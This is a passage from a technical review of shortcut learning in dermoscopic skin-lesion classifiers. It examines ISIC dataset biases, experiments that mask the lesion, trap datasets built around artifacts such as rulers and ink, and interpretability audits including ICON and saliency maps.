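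The "external" pictures come closest to testing the algorithms on unseen clinics. They presumably came from Turkey, New Zealand, Sweden and Argentina, which supplied no training pictures. The algorithms did at least as well on them as on the Barcelona and Queensland pictures, although the lesions may have been easier. The 2019 challenge therefore gives some evidence that a familiar source with a skewed mix of diagnoses can mislead a classifier, but little evidence that accuracy drops sharply whenever pictures come from a new clinic.

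In the same analysis, the algorithms recognised 53% of the melanomas with pen marks in the picture and 71% of those without. This seems to conflict with the Heidelberg experiment, in which ink raised melanoma scores. But the two percentages come from different lesions, and one hospital may mark more of its difficult lesions than another.

### Cleaned sets and the problems left in them

Cassidy and colleagues published a list of the pictures that remained after their search. Only 4,905 of these showed melanoma and 52,082 did not, so they dropped most of the non-melanoma pictures to leave 4,905 of each. The ISIC archive now offers this set as ISIC Balanced. Its 9,810 pictures show 6,558 identified lesions, so a random split by picture could still put pictures of the same lesion on both sides.

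The set may also let models use image source as a new shortcut, because balancing the two diagnoses does not balance the clinics within each one. By Cassidy and colleagues' counts, the 2020 challenge supplied about 62% of the non-melanoma pictures available for the set but at most 12% of the melanomas. If they dropped pictures at random, a model that could only tell 2020 pictures from earlier ones would have an AUC of about 0.75 for detecting melanoma.

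Their own results partly fit this suspicion. They trained 19 networks on the balanced set and got AUCs between 0.46 and 0.56 on the 2017 test set, which is about chance. The causes they suggested included the small training set, and noise such as hair and pen marks. A network that had learned to recognise the 2020 pictures would also do badly on the 2017 test set, which contains none of them. But recognising the year wouldn't help within the 2020 test set either, and the best network reached an AUC of 0.80 there. That network may have used real signs of disease, or differences between the five contributing clinics.

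Cassidy and colleagues also labelled artifacts in the set and found dark dermoscope borders much less often in melanoma pictures than in the others. Earlier studies reported the opposite. If the 2020 pictures have more dark borders, the reversal is another by-product of how the set was pooled.

The official files for the 2020 challenge still contain 425 duplicate pictures, which were included through a clerical error, according to *A patient-centric dataset of images and metadata for identifying melanomas*. The organisers left them in so that the data would match what competitors had used. They published a list of the duplicates, but a user who doesn't look for it will train on the copies.

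New test sets can repeat pictures from older collections. *Early-Stage Melanoma Benchmark Dataset* removed 146 pictures that shared an identifier with pictures in the ISIC challenges. It then compared the images themselves and found 33 more duplicates under different identifiers, so checking identifiers alone would have missed about one duplicate in five.

A collection from a single hospital can test a classifier on an unseen clinic if the classifier wasn't trained on images from that hospital. *A Global Atlas of Digital Dermatology to Map Innovation and Disparities* (2026) lists 1,635 dermoscopic images from the Hospital Italiano in Buenos Aires and 8,984 from Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York. The New York images are a poor test for a network trained on the 2019 or 2020 challenge, because that hospital contributed to both.

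Wegley et al. and Gómez-Martínez et al. have since added artifact masks and labels to the 2019 pictures, but these don't identify the clinic each picture came from. The clinic matters even in a study of rulers alone, because comparing pictures with and without a ruler within one clinic's series removes most of the differences in camera and patients that would otherwise be mistaken for an effect of the ruler.

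## Classifiers trained with the lesion hidden

A network that recognises the clinic could get many diagnoses right without using the lesion. In *(De)Constructing Bias on Skin Lesion Datasets*, Bissoto, Fornaciali and colleagues (2019) tested this by blacking out more and more of each image and training new networks at each stage.

### Removing the lesion in stages

They used 2,594 ISIC images and 872 images from the Interactive Atlas of Dermoscopy, all of melanomas, nevi or seborrheic keratoses. Every network was an Inception-v4, a standard CNN that takes images of 299 × 299 pixels. There were four versions of each image:

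- the whole image;
- the image with the lesion's pixels turned black, which removes its colour and texture but leaves its outline;
- the image with a black box over the lesion, which hides the outline but leaves the height and width;
- the image with the box enlarged to at least 250 × 250 pixels, about 70% of the picture, which hides the size of all but the largest lesions.

If the lesion is in the centre, the enlarged box leaves a strip about 25 pixels wide visible around the edge of the image. If it is off-centre, part of the box falls outside the image and more skin stays visible.

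Bissoto and colleagues trained and tested each network on the same version of the images. In one design, they randomly split the ISIC images ten times, using 70% for training and 30% for testing each time. In another, they trained on all the ISIC images and tested on the Atlas. They gave the exact AUCs in their 2020 follow-up.

| Version of the images | AUC on ISIC | AUC on the Atlas |
|---|---|---|
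| Whole image | 0.863 | 0.835 |
| Lesion black, outline visible | 0.773 | 0.723 |
| Black box over the lesion | 0.771 | 0.713 |
| Box covering about 70% of the image | 0.711 | 0.715 |

As a check, they also trained and tested a network on entirely black images, and its AUC was 0.50.

The Atlas grades each lesion by how hard it is to diagnose. For the hardest lesions, hiding the lesion barely changed the AUC, which stayed above chance. Bissoto and colleagues concluded that the network was probably exploiting artifacts and other dataset bias. But a network that used the lesion could also have scored about the same on these cases as one that used only the surrounding skin.

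They also ran the experiment in reverse, starting with clinical information and adding to it. ISIC provides maps of five features that dermatologists look for, such as the pigment network, a mesh of brown lines. Networks trained only on these maps, or only on the pixels inside the mapped areas, did worse than networks trained on the skin with the lesion hidden. Adding the maps to whole images didn't improve results. The maps may be poor training data, because they record where a feature is but not whether it looks regular or atypical, which is often what matters for the diagnosis.

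### The comparison with dermatologists

Bissoto and colleagues cite a figure of 0.67 for dermatologists, and they called the results with the largest box shocking because those were higher. *Comparing artificial intelligence algorithms to 157 German dermatologists* (Brinker, Hekler and colleagues, 2019) is the source of that figure. The dermatologists looked at 100 dermoscopic images from the ISIC archive, 80 of nevi and 20 of melanomas, and for each one chose either biopsy or further treatment, or reassuring the patient.

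These yes-or-no answers give one sensitivity (74.1%) and one specificity (60.0%), which Brinker and colleagues averaged and reported as the area under the curve (AUC). This average is usually lower than the AUC from graded scores. For example, the nine invented lesions from the start have an AUC of 0.85, but the average of sensitivity and specificity at a threshold of 0.5 is only 0.775. If the dermatologists' suspicion followed two bell curves of equal width, one for nevi and one for melanomas, their answers would correspond to an AUC of about 0.74, slightly higher than the networks' 0.711 and 0.715.

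The benchmark is also low for other reasons. Fifty-six percent of the dermatologists were still in training. Brinker and colleagues cite an earlier study by Hänßle and colleagues in which dermatologists had a sensitivity of 86.6% and a specificity of 71.3%, an average of 0.79. The networks never scored the 100 benchmark images.

A better human comparison for the Atlas is the 7-point checklist, which adds up points for features that a dermatologist has recorded in the lesion. Its AUC on the same images was 0.917. Bissoto and colleagues thought this was too optimistic, because the compilers of a teaching collection pick clear examples. That is a good reason not to compare a network's Atlas score with dermatologists' answers on other images. The argument about shortcuts depends on the networks scoring above 0.50, the AUC expected by chance.

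### Silhouettes and corner crops

In *Improving Lesion Detection by exploring bias on Skin Lesion dataset*, Trivedi, Muppalla and colleagues (2020) objected that boxes ignore the lesion's shape, which matters for diagnosis, so they made masks that follow it. Their program turned each HAM10000 picture grey, found the brightness that best separated lesion from skin, removed small specks such as hairs, and widened the mask to take in some nearby skin. They then trained VGG16, an older CNN, to separate benign from malignant lesions.

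| Training and test images | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Whole images | 82.2% |
| Masks alone, four settings | 80.88% each time |
| Images combined with the masks, four settings | 80.06% to 81.7% |

Trivedi and colleagues took this to confirm the 2019 result, but four different sets of masks are unlikely to give the same accuracy to two decimal places unless the network gave every picture the same answer. HAM10000 pictures are 80.5% benign by the class counts in *A novel framework of multiclass skin lesion recognition from dermoscopic images*, if melanomas, basal cell carcinomas and actinic keratoses count as malignant. A network that always answers "benign" would therefore score about 80.5%, and could easily score 80.88% on a random test set. Even the network trained on whole images was barely better. The experiment can't show whether the masks or the skin hold any information, which an AUC could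 have shown.

The largest repetition has a similar problem. In *Unmasking Biases and Reliability Concerns in Convolutional Neural Networks Analysis of Cancer*, Okonoda, Martinez and colleagues (2026) cut 20 × 20 pixel squares from the four corners and the centre of each image in 13 cancer data sets, and trained four CNNs on each set of squares. On DermaMNIST, the benchmark made from HAM10000, the networks correctly classified 94.4% to 95.0% of whole images and 93.42% of corner squares.

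That last figure was the same in all 16 training runs, one for each combination of four networks and four corners. The networks must have been classifying every image as benign.

The number is odd. Okonoda and colleagues list melanoma and basal cell carcinoma as the cancers, and these make up 16.2% of HAM10000, so always answering "benign" should score about 83.8%. The same answer would score 93.45% if the "cancer" group were basal cell carcinomas and vascular lesions, which together make up 6.55%. The labels may have been mixed up, with vascular lesions taking the place of melanomas. If so, the experiment didn't test melanoma detection.

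Okonoda and colleagues also repeated the DermaMNIST test with 458 images in each class, and report accuracies above 90% for many of the background squares. The test images probably weren't balanced, however, which weakens this evidence. In the matching rerun on images of colon tissue, one network scored exactly 81.3649% on squares from three different corners. A network that always gives the same answer would repeat its score in this way, but on a balanced test set that score would be 50%.

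The paper also covers the ISIC challenge sets from 2016 to 2019 and compares accuracy with a chance level of 50%. Only 19% of the 2016 and 2017 training images were melanomas, so the baseline for images with that mix should be about 81%, the accuracy of always answering "not melanoma". For skin lesions, the 2019 experiment and its 2020 follow-up are still much better evidence than either repetition, mainly because they report AUC.

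### The argument, premise by premise

The 2019 argument is that because the networks still beat chance with the lesion removed from the images, whatever remains carries information about the diagnosis. Bissoto and colleagues went further and attributed this to bias in the data sets, which they thought also inflated the scores of ordinary classifiers.

The masking hid most of the lesion. People had outlined the ISIC lesions, so the boxes over them should be accurate. A program outlined the Atlas lesions, and where it drew the outline too small, some of the lesion's edge may have shown around the box. Enlarging the box should have covered nearly all of these edges, and doing so didn't lower the Atlas score. Trivedi and colleagues' masks are less reliable because they missed some faint lesions completely. A mask that keeps the lesion's shape also leaves a real sign of melanoma in the image.

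The networks clearly beat chance. Their AUC of 0.711 on ISIC varied by only about 0.016 between runs, and the test with black images makes a fault in the scoring procedure unlikely.

But an entirely black image has no box in it. That check can't detect information that the box itself adds.

### What the black box gives away

A box drawn to fit the lesion shows the lesion's size and its position in the frame, and both can be related to the diagnosis. Melanomas tend to be larger than moles, and one clinic may centre lesions more carefully than another.

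Bissoto and colleagues measured this in 2020, in an experiment they had designed to study the background. They averaged all the training images into one blurry picture, used it to replace everything outside the lesion in every image, and repeated the four stages with the same type of network and the same splits. With a box over the lesion and the same background in every image, the images differ only in the size and position of the box.

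| Version of the images | ISIC, real skin | ISIC, identical background | Atlas, real skin | Atlas, identical background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black box over the lesion | 0.771 | 0.670 | 0.713 | 0.672 |
| Box covering about 70% | 0.711 | 0.598 | 0.715 | 0.641 |

The largest box alone gave an AUC 0.098 above chance on ISIC, compared with 0.211 above chance when the real skin was also visible. On the Atlas, the figures were 0.141 and 0.215. Roughly half to two thirds of the above-chance performance with skin visible could therefore come from the masking, though these shares are rough because a network given both kinds of information may use the box less.

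The follow-up also looked at which images a trained network treats as similar. With whole images, small and large lesions appeared in the same groups. With boxes, the size and position of the lesion affected the grouping much more. In one case, the network grouped together images with coloured patches, even though the patches were no longer visible, because their lesions were all on the left of the frame.

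In *Mask of truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2024) found an extreme case of this in photographs of the back of the eye, which doctors use to detect glaucoma. They trained a network on images that showed only the optic disc. When they slightly widened the visible area in the test images of one class, the AUC rose to 1.0.

Bissoto and colleagues point out that size in pixels isn't a reliable sign of disease either, because photographers use different magnifications and a small mole can fill the frame. Real skin around the box may let a network correct for this, because a ruler or the thickness of the hairs indicates the picture's scale. Together with the box, the scale would give the lesion's true diameter. The network would then be using an artifact to work out something a dermatologist also wants to know.

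A mask of the same size and position in every image would not reveal the lesion's size or position. But it would have to cover every lesion completely, so in practice it would work only for images with a small, centred lesion.

### What else is in the strip of skin

With the largest box, the real skin raised the AUC by 0.113 on ISIC and 0.074 on the Atlas, several times the variation between runs.

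On ISIC, artifacts are the most obvious possible cues for a classifier trained with the lesion hidden. When Bissoto and colleagues covered 90% of each image, their artifact detectors still had an AUC of 0.881 for rulers, 0.814 for ink, 0.807 for dark corners and 0.793 for hair. A network trained on the surroundings could learn any link between these artifacts and the diagnosis, although the links the researchers found were modest.

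Patches can't explain the Atlas result because the Atlas has none, and dark corners are too rare there to change the AUC much. The ink detector, trained on ISIC, had an AUC of 0.501 on the covered Atlas images, about chance, so a diagnostic network trained on ISIC probably couldn't have used ink there either. Hair and rulers remain possible explanations, since their detectors had AUCs of 0.714 and 0.623.

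Differences between clinics and cameras could also raise the ISIC score, because the random splits put pictures from the same sources into both the training and test sets. These differences should help much less on a collection from elsewhere, yet the AUC with the largest box was as high on the Atlas as on ISIC. Bissoto and colleagues suggested that the two collections may share the same bias. This could happen if, for example, dermatologists in both places tended to use a different instrument for lesions that worried them.

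The other possibility is that the skin around a lesion holds legitimate evidence. Bissoto and colleagues considered this in 2019 and thought it unlikely, because the scoring rules that dermatologists learn use nothing outside the lesion. But they also wrote in that paper that dermatologists go beyond those rules and consider the patient's age and sex and the lesion's location. Wrinkles and sun damage give some indication of age, and skin on the back looks different from skin on the sole. These signs would carry over from ISIC to the Atlas, as the networks' performance did. By 2020, Bissoto and colleagues accepted this possibility.

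Skin tone is less clearly a shortcut. *CAMEO* describes healthy skin as carrying no diagnostic information, and treats its tone as a shortcut that a model can learn when one diagnosis is photographed more often on lighter skin. But skin cancer is rarer in people with dark skin, so tone is also a risk factor. A classifier that used tone would still lower its scores for melanomas on dark skin, making it worse for patients who, as Trivedi and colleagues note, already tend to be diagnosed later.

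One way to test the legitimate explanation is to train a simple model on age, sex and body site alone, and see whether a network trained on the surroundings does better. If it doesn't, the skin may contribute little beyond those facts. Another is to show dermatologists the masked images. Sourget and colleagues ran both kinds of test on chest X-rays. Networks trained on X-rays with the lungs removed did better than a model that used only the patient's birth year, sex and the direction of the X-ray. A radiology resident shown X-rays without the lungs found the disease in only 2 of 35 cases, so the networks were probably not relying on signs a doctor would recognise. Nobody seems to have tested dermatologists on masked skin lesions in this way.

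### Does a network trained on whole images use the background?

If the surroundings of a lesion carry information, a network trained only on them has to use it, but a network trained on whole images also has the lesion and may not need the surroundings.

Large lesions, for example, leave less skin visible. If a narrow strip of skin appears in 40% of melanoma images and 20% of nevus images, then seeing one doubles the odds of melanoma when the lesion is hidden. When the lesion is visible, the network can already see its size. Among lesions of the same size, the strip is about as narrow for nevi as for melanomas, so it barely changes the odds and adds little to the network's prediction.

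Sourget and colleagues point out that Bissoto and colleagues tested each of their 2019 networks only on the kind of images it had been trained on. The results therefore show what a network can learn from a lesion's surroundings, but not whether or how an ordinary classifier uses them.

Sourget and colleagues trained networks on whole chest X-rays and eye photographs, then tested them on images with the lungs or optic disc hidden, and on images with everything else hidden. On chest X-rays, the networks did better without the lungs than with only the lungs. On eye photographs, even networks trained and tested without the optic disc were close to chance, with AUCs of 0.58 and 0.44 for two kinds of mask, so the background there seems to contain little that a network could use. The results therefore depend on the data set, and there is no reason to assume that the chest X-ray result applies to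 skin lesions.

This test can mislead because a network trained on whole images was not trained on large black areas and may score them arbitrarily. The network may still use the background in ordinary images even if its AUC falls to chance with the lesion hidden. If the AUC stays above chance, the network responds to something in the background or to the shape of the mask, at least when the lesion is missing.

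Removing the background also doesn't establish whether a classifier relies on shortcuts. Mahbod, Tschandl and colleagues (2020), in *The Effects of Skin Lesion Segmentation on the Performance of Dermatoscopic Image*, found that classification became significantly worse without the background. But they also cite evidence that a lesion's colour compared with the surrounding skin is useful for diagnosis. A network needs to see both the lesion and the skin around it to make that comparison, so hiding the lesion would not reveal this legitimate use of the background.

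A better test keeps the lesion and changes what is around it. *Noise or Signal* (2020) similarly put the same object on different backgrounds in everyday photographs. Networks often misclassified objects they had previously recognised when the background changed, up to 87.5% of the time when the researchers chose the worst background. More accurate networks depended less on the background, so a result from 2019 may not hold for a stronger classifier.

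For skin lesions, a researcher would take a classifier trained on whole images, cut out each test lesion, and paste it once into the skin from a melanoma picture and once into the skin from a nevus picture. Both copies would have a seam, so the seam alone shouldn't favour either diagnosis. If the copies on melanoma backgrounds got higher melanoma scores on average, the classifier would be using the background even when the lesion is fully visible. The two backgrounds would need to match in skin tone, because a brown mole looks darker on pale skin. Also matching them for age and body site would remove much of the legitimate evidence, and matching them for clinic would show whether the camera caused the remaining difference.

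## Classifiers trained with a controlled link between artifact and diagnosis

The masked-image experiments couldn't show which cues around a lesion the networks had used, because nobody knew every link between background and diagnosis in the training images. Researchers can avoid this problem by creating the link themselves. They add an artifact to a chosen share of the training images with one diagnosis, train a network, and then test it on images of each test lesion with and without the artifact. A second network, trained on the unaltered images, is the control. If only the first network depends on the artifact, it learned to do so from the altered images.

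Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei's skewed ink network was an experiment of this kind with a single setting. Later studies varied how common the artifact was, which is different from how reliably it predicts the diagnosis. If 40% of melanomas and 10% of nevi carry a frame, a frame multiplies the odds of melanoma by 4. If 40% of melanomas and no nevi carry one, every framed lesion is a melanoma. Raising the 40% to 90% doesn't change that, but it makes the frame useful on more images and makes its absence stronger evidence against melanoma.

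### Template artifacts on three architectures

Katsch, Rinner and Tschandl (2022), in *Comparison of convolutional neural network architectures for robustness against common artefacts*, searched three public collections for common artifacts and made templates to lay over any dermoscopic image. They trained networks on HAM10000 with and without these overlays, then added artifacts to the test images.

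They compared three architectures. ResNet-34 assigns one label to the whole image. Faster R-CNN draws boxes around objects and classifies each one. Mask R-CNN does the same and also outlines each object pixel by pixel.

They measured performance by the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of lesions called malignant that are malignant, and recall is the same as sensitivity. The curve plots precision against recall as the threshold changes. A perfect ranking has an area of 1, and a random one has an area close to the share of malignant lesions. For the nine invented lesions introduced at the start, the area is about 0.85, compared with 0.44 by chance.

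When every test image had an added artifact, the performance of the networks trained on regular images fell by 0.030 (ResNet-34), 0.045 (Faster R-CNN) and 0.011 (Mask R-CNN). Mask R-CNN is essentially Faster R-CNN with an outlining task added, so learning to outline the lesion may have helped the network separate it from whatever lay beside it. Learning to draw a box around the lesion was not enough, perhaps because the box also contains skin and anything on it.

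These losses may understate the harm in a clinic because the area, like the AUC, ignores any shift that raises every score equally.

The changes became statistically significant only when at least 40% of the test images had added artifacts. Rarer artifacts may still do harm. In the 2019 ISIC set, 2.5% of pictures contain ink, so ink could make the classifier's score wrong for every one of them and barely change the overall result.

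Katsch and colleagues also trained networks on images where only one class had added artifacts, and performance fell again. A network trained on regular images can fail because an added artifact hides something or looks unfamiliar. When only one class has the artifact in training, the network can also learn it as a sign of that class.

### How a trap set works

Bissoto and colleagues built their trap sets by sorting existing, unaltered images so that the link between artifact and diagnosis was stronger in training and reversed in testing.

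Suppose a collection has pictures of 100 melanomas and 100 nevi, and half of each group show a ruler. The researcher puts 40 melanomas with rulers and 10 without into the training set, along with 10 nevi with rulers and 40 without. The remaining pictures form the test set, where 10 of the 50 melanomas and 40 of the 50 nevi have rulers. A model that used only the ruler would have an AUC of 0.80 on the training set and 0.20 on the test set.

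*Artifact-Based Domain Generalization of Skin Lesion Models* added a strength setting between 0 and 1, which controls the probability that each image is chosen by the trap rule rather than at random. The split is random at 0 and follows the trap rule throughout at 1. In the invented collection, at a strength of 0.5, about 65% of the training melanomas and 35% of the training nevi would have rulers, so the ruler-only model would have an AUC of about 0.65 in training and 0.35 in testing.

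The researchers applied this to 20,602 images from the 2019 ISIC challenge, leaving out basal and squamous cell carcinomas. The table gives the correlation between each artifact and melanoma, first in the training set and then in the test set. A positive number means the artifact is more common in melanoma images.

| Artifact | Strength 0 | Strength 0.5 | Strength 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rulers | 0.14 / 0.16 | 0.25 / −0.07 | 0.35 / −0.34 |
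| Dark corners | 0.12 / 0.14 | 0.23 / −0.13 | 0.36 / −0.44 |
| Hair | −0.10 / −0.11 | −0.19 / 0.08 | −0.28 / 0.30 |
| Ink | 0.02 / 0.03 | 0.05 / −0.03 | 0.10 / −0.11 |
| Gel bubbles | 0.06 / 0.05 | 0.05 / 0.04 | 0.06 / 0.05 |
| Patches | −0.14 / −0.15 | −0.11 / −0.22 | −0.06 / −0.32 |

An ordinary ResNet-50 averaged an AUC of only 0.58 over ten runs at strength 1. Its AUC rose above 0.72 when the researchers enlarged the lesion in each test picture and replaced the surrounding skin with noise, so the model had still learned something about lesions.

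The trap does not work for every artifact. Gel bubbles are only weakly linked to diagnosis, and the link is almost the same in the training and test sets at every strength. Patches are linked to benign lesions in both sets at every strength, and at strength 1 the link is stronger in the test set. The shortcut would therefore raise the test score of a network that has learned to call any lesion beside a patch benign. Sorting the pictures differently can't fix this, because the archive has almost no melanomas with patches to put in the test set. To test whether a network misses melanomas beside patches, someone has to add patches to melanoma pictures.

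A low trap score also doesn't show which cue caused the network's errors. Artifacts occur at different rates in different collections, so sorting pictures by dark corners or hair probably also sorts them by clinic and camera. The network may have learned to recognise the camera and failed when the link between camera and diagnosis reversed.

### Five trap sets that are nearly one

The 2020 trap sets became a standard test for methods that remove biases. The five released versions were supposed to have different degrees of bias. In *SWORDBENCH*, which presents a benchmark for methods that edit a vision model's internal representations, Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) found that the versions share many images and have statistically similar bias, so they used only one.

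Anyone who averages results over the five sets will see a misleadingly small spread between them, because the networks were trained and tested on many of the same pictures. The sets also cannot be used to test whether a method performs worse as the bias grows.

Zaigrajew and colleagues also found that the validation images, which researchers use to choose settings and decide when to stop training, are a subset of the training images. In the first set, the 1,822 training images and 772 test images add up to 2,594, the whole 2018 collection, so the 259 validation images must overlap with them. A network can score well on these validation images by memorising them, so choosing the network with the best validation score may favour the one that has memorised most.

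In that set, rulers appear in 81% of the melanoma images and 31% of the benign images used for training, compared with 8% and 86% in the test set. A model that used only the presence of a ruler would have an AUC of 0.75 in training and 0.11 in testing. The trap is therefore severe, although its severity doesn't vary across the five versions.

Zaigrajew and colleagues got the files from another group's benchmark repository, so some of the faults may have come from there. The criticism doesn't apply to the adjustable 2022 version, whose correlations do change with the strength setting.

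### Ten networks with a known shortcut

Researchers can test tools that are meant to show what a network has learned by using them on networks whose learned features are already known. Rane and colleagues trained a set of such networks to test ICON (Independent Canonical Concepts), their method for measuring how much a network relies on a given artifact.

One experiment used the 24,536 ISIC 2019 images that had no natural black frame. An artificial frame, like the edge of a microscope's view, was pasted onto 0% to 90% of the melanomas, in steps of 10 percentage points, and onto no images of other diagnoses. A VGG-16 was trained on each version of the dataset.

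The study compared each network's balanced accuracy on test images framed at the same rate as its training images with that on the same images without frames, to measure how much the network relied on the frame. The difference was 0.2 percentage points for the network trained with frames on 10% of melanomas, 1.3 points at 40% and 7.0 points at 90%.

These numbers look small because balanced accuracy averages over all the diagnoses, and only the melanoma pictures differ between the two test sets. With eight or nine diagnoses in the average, a 7.0-point difference means the share of melanomas the network recognised fell by about 60 points when the frames disappeared. The same calculation gives about 11 points at 40% and 2 points at 10%.

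The odds rule may explain why the damage grows so quickly. When 40% of the training melanomas have frames, the absence of a frame multiplies the odds of melanoma by 0.6. When 90% have them, the multiplier is 0.1, so the network learns to treat a missing frame as strong evidence against melanoma. A melanoma that would score 0.70 on its appearance would score 0.58 without a frame in the first case and 0.19 in the second.

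Rane and colleagues split the data at random by image, so pictures of one lesion can fall on both sides of the split. Such leakage can hide a shortcut, and it probably makes the differences too small.

### How ICON assigns importance

ICON needs a trained network and an audit set of at least a few hundred images that were not used to train the network, each labelled with its diagnosis and any artifacts. It works on one layer of the network at a time.

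1. Run the audit images through the network and record the layer's activations in a table with one row per image. Make a second table with a column for each artifact and each diagnosis. Rescale every column to the same mean and spread.
2. Find a weighted sum of the activations and a weighted sum of the labels that vary together as strongly as possible. Statisticians call this partial least squares.
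3. Subtract what each sum explains from its own table and repeat the search on the remainder. Stop when a new pair of sums would explain less than 1% of the squared covariance between the tables.
4. For each pair, calculate how much of the layer's variance the activation sum accounts for, and how much of that the labels can predict.
5. Divide this amount among the labels in order of their squared weights in the pair. The label with the largest weight gets all the variance it can explain, the next gets only what it explains beyond that, and so on.
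6. Add up each label's share over all the pairs. Whatever no label explains is the unexplained share, so the total is always 100%.

Step 5 is the main difference from older methods. Suppose the frames in the audit set are mostly on melanomas, so that the two labels have a correlation of 0.60. If a network doesn't use the frame and its melanoma output has a correlation of 0.80 with the diagnosis, the output will still have a correlation of 0.48 with the frame, because frames and melanomas occur together. Taken alone, the frame explains 23% of the variance in the output (0.48²). ICON accounts for the diagnosis first, which explains 64% of the variance. The frame explains none of the rest, so its share is 0%.

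The rule that prevents this false alarm can also hide a real shortcut. Suppose a network uses both the frame and signs of melanoma, and its output has a correlation of 0.70 with melanoma and 0.65 with the frame. The rule again credits the diagnosis first, with 49% of the variance in the output. The frame gets only 8%, although it would explain 42% alone. Rane and colleagues chose the rule to reduce false positives, because no calculation can determine which of two labels accounts for the variance they share. Someone auditing a medical product might prefer more false alarms to a missed shortcut.

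### ICON against probes and concept vectors

Rane and colleagues compared ICON with three older methods, including the linear probe, which can show that a layer represents an artifact but not that the network uses it.

The other two methods use concept activation vectors. Each finds a direction in the layer's activations that corresponds to the artifact, then tests whether a small step in that direction changes the network's output. The classic version gets the direction from a probe. The signal version takes the average activation on pictures with the artifact and subtracts the average on pictures without it.

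In the first test, all ten networks processed the same audit images, in which 10% of the melanomas had frames. At the output, the frame accounted for about 0% of the variance that ICON could attribute to any label in the clean network, and 43% in the network trained at 90%. The older methods showed only slight and inconsistent differences between the clean network and the one trained at 40%.

ICON also showed whether a network used the frame for its prediction or only detected it. The frame appeared in the early layers of both the clean network and the network trained at 40%, as expected, because it was in the pictures. In the clean network it disappeared from the fourth layer before the output onward, while in the other network it kept a large share all the way to the output.

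In another test, Rane and colleagues pasted a printed timestamp, which no training set contained, onto more and more of the framed pictures and audited the network trained at 40%. As the correlation between timestamp and frame rose from 0.32 to 0.95, the timestamp's share stayed below 1% under ICON. The probe's score rose with the correlation, as it had when they audited the clean network for the frame. The signal vector stayed at about 9%, and the classic vector varied between 0.5% and 11% across audit sets.

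The two tests for false positives rest on the assumption that a network can't use something it never saw. A network can't have learned to link an unfamiliar object to a diagnosis, but the object can still change its score. An earlier study used inserted red circles to check for this. Running the clean network on the same pictures with and without a frame would have measured the effect directly.

The evidence that ICON can detect shortcuts also has a gap. Rane and colleagues tested for false positives at correlations up to 0.95, but they audited the biased networks for the frame only on images where frame and melanoma had a correlation of 0.30. At a much higher correlation, as an auditor with a skewed collection would face, ICON could attribute most of the frame's effect on the network to the diagnosis.

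A simulation by Rane and colleagues gives more general support. They generated small images of coloured shapes in which they knew how much each of 100 labels affected a network's activations, and only 15 of the labels had any effect. They scored error from 0 for perfect recovery of the true shares to 1 for complete disagreement. ICON's error in the two hidden layers was 0.34 and 0.22, compared with 0.52 and 0.39 for the best competing method. At the final output, a standard regression method did slightly better than ICON, with an error of 0.14 against 0.15. An error of 0.22 means that ICON assigned about a fifth of the importance to the wrong labels.

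Its accuracy levelled off at about 250 audit images, compared with about 5,000 for the closest competing method. Needing fewer images is useful in dermatology, where someone has to label the artifacts by hand.

### What ICON found for rulers

Work with ICON has not yet established how much networks rely on the archive's own artifacts. Rane and colleagues included seven natural artifacts in their audit, including rulers, band-aids and skin markers. They charted the shares for all of them but gave numbers only for the frame and the timestamp. For rulers, they report only the count and the correlation with melanoma discussed earlier, which describe the data, not the network.

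Even an exact share for rulers would be hard to interpret. With 260 rulers labelled in the whole collection, a random tenth held out for testing would contain about 26. Broader counts found several thousand rulers, so many of the images labelled as having no ruler probably have one, which would make any difference between the groups harder to detect.

A more basic difficulty is that ICON measures the share of variance an artifact explains over the whole audit set, and a rare artifact can't explain much. Suppose rulers appear in 1% of pictures and multiply the odds of melanoma by 27, the earlier estimate from the narrow ruler labels. If the network's log-odds have a standard deviation of 3 across the audit set, rulers would explain only about 1% of their variance. When an artifact had no learned effect, Rane and colleagues counted any share below 1% as correct. But a share that small could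 also come from a rare artifact that causes severe errors for the few patients whose pictures contain it.

A linear method also couldn't link most of the activity inside these networks to the labels. The unexplained share was about 80% or more in every hidden layer of the clean network and the one trained at 40%. At the output, it was about 55% for the clean network and 42% for the biased one. Some of this activity may reflect real signs of disease that the diagnosis labels don't capture, and some may reflect cameras, clinics or other shortcuts that nobody listed. Rane and colleagues recommend confirming whatever ICON flags with a separate test, because ICON only observes the network and doesn't intervene on it.

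Zaigrajew and colleagues offer a reason to distrust the directions that concept vectors use. They calculated directions for four artifacts (dark corners, hair, gel bubbles and rulers) in DINOv2, a large pretrained vision model, and removed each direction from the representations of pictures without that artifact. If the direction captured only the artifact, removing it should have changed nothing. Accuracy changed by an average of 9.0 points when they calculated directions as the difference between averages, as the signal version does, and by 1.6 points when they used a linear support vector machine. Both estimates are uncertain because they average over only four artifacts. The two methods were almost equally good at detecting the artifacts (AUCs of 0.86 and 0.91), so a direction that detects an artifact accurately may still capture other information.

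### Saliency maps

Saliency maps are heat maps of the image regions that most affect a network's output, like those Winkler and colleagues made for the inked nevi. *Artifact-Based Domain Generalization of Skin Lesion Models* used ScoreCAM, a version that masks the picture with the network's activation patterns and highlights the regions that keep the score high.

The researchers compared an ordinary network with one trained to resist artifacts, both at trap strength 1. They reported many cases in which the ordinary network's map highlighted a ruler. In these cases, the other network's map often highlighted the lesion, and its prediction was correct. The reverse happened considerably less often.

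The paper describes its published examples as cherry-picked. All are malignant lesions that one of the networks misclassified and whose map focused on an artifact, so they can't show how common the problem is. The paper gives no counts for the wider set.

At strength 1, rulers were associated with melanoma in the training set, so a network that relied on the ruler should correctly classify a melanoma with a ruler as malignant. If it classified the melanoma as benign while its saliency map highlighted the ruler, the ruler shortcut doesn't explain the error. Hair, which was associated with benign lesions in training, might have outweighed the ruler, or the map might have marked a region that had little to do with the decision. A saliency map can't separate these possibilities because it shows where the network responded but not whether the response pushed the diagnosis toward benign or malignant.

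Saliency maps are therefore useful for suggesting which artifact to test, but not for measuring how much a network relies on it or for ruling out that reliance. A controlled test could also check the maps themselves. Rane and colleagues' ten networks have a known dependence on the frame, so a trustworthy map should highlight the frame more as the dependence grows, and not highlight it in the clean network. Nobody seems to have tried this on skin lesions.

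### Planted artifacts may be easier to learn

Controlled experiments give the network an unusually good shortcut. The pasted frame looked nearly the same each time and appeared on images of only one diagnosis, whereas real rulers vary in size, position and style and also appear beside benign moles. A network may quickly learn the artificial link but learn the natural one slowly or not at all.

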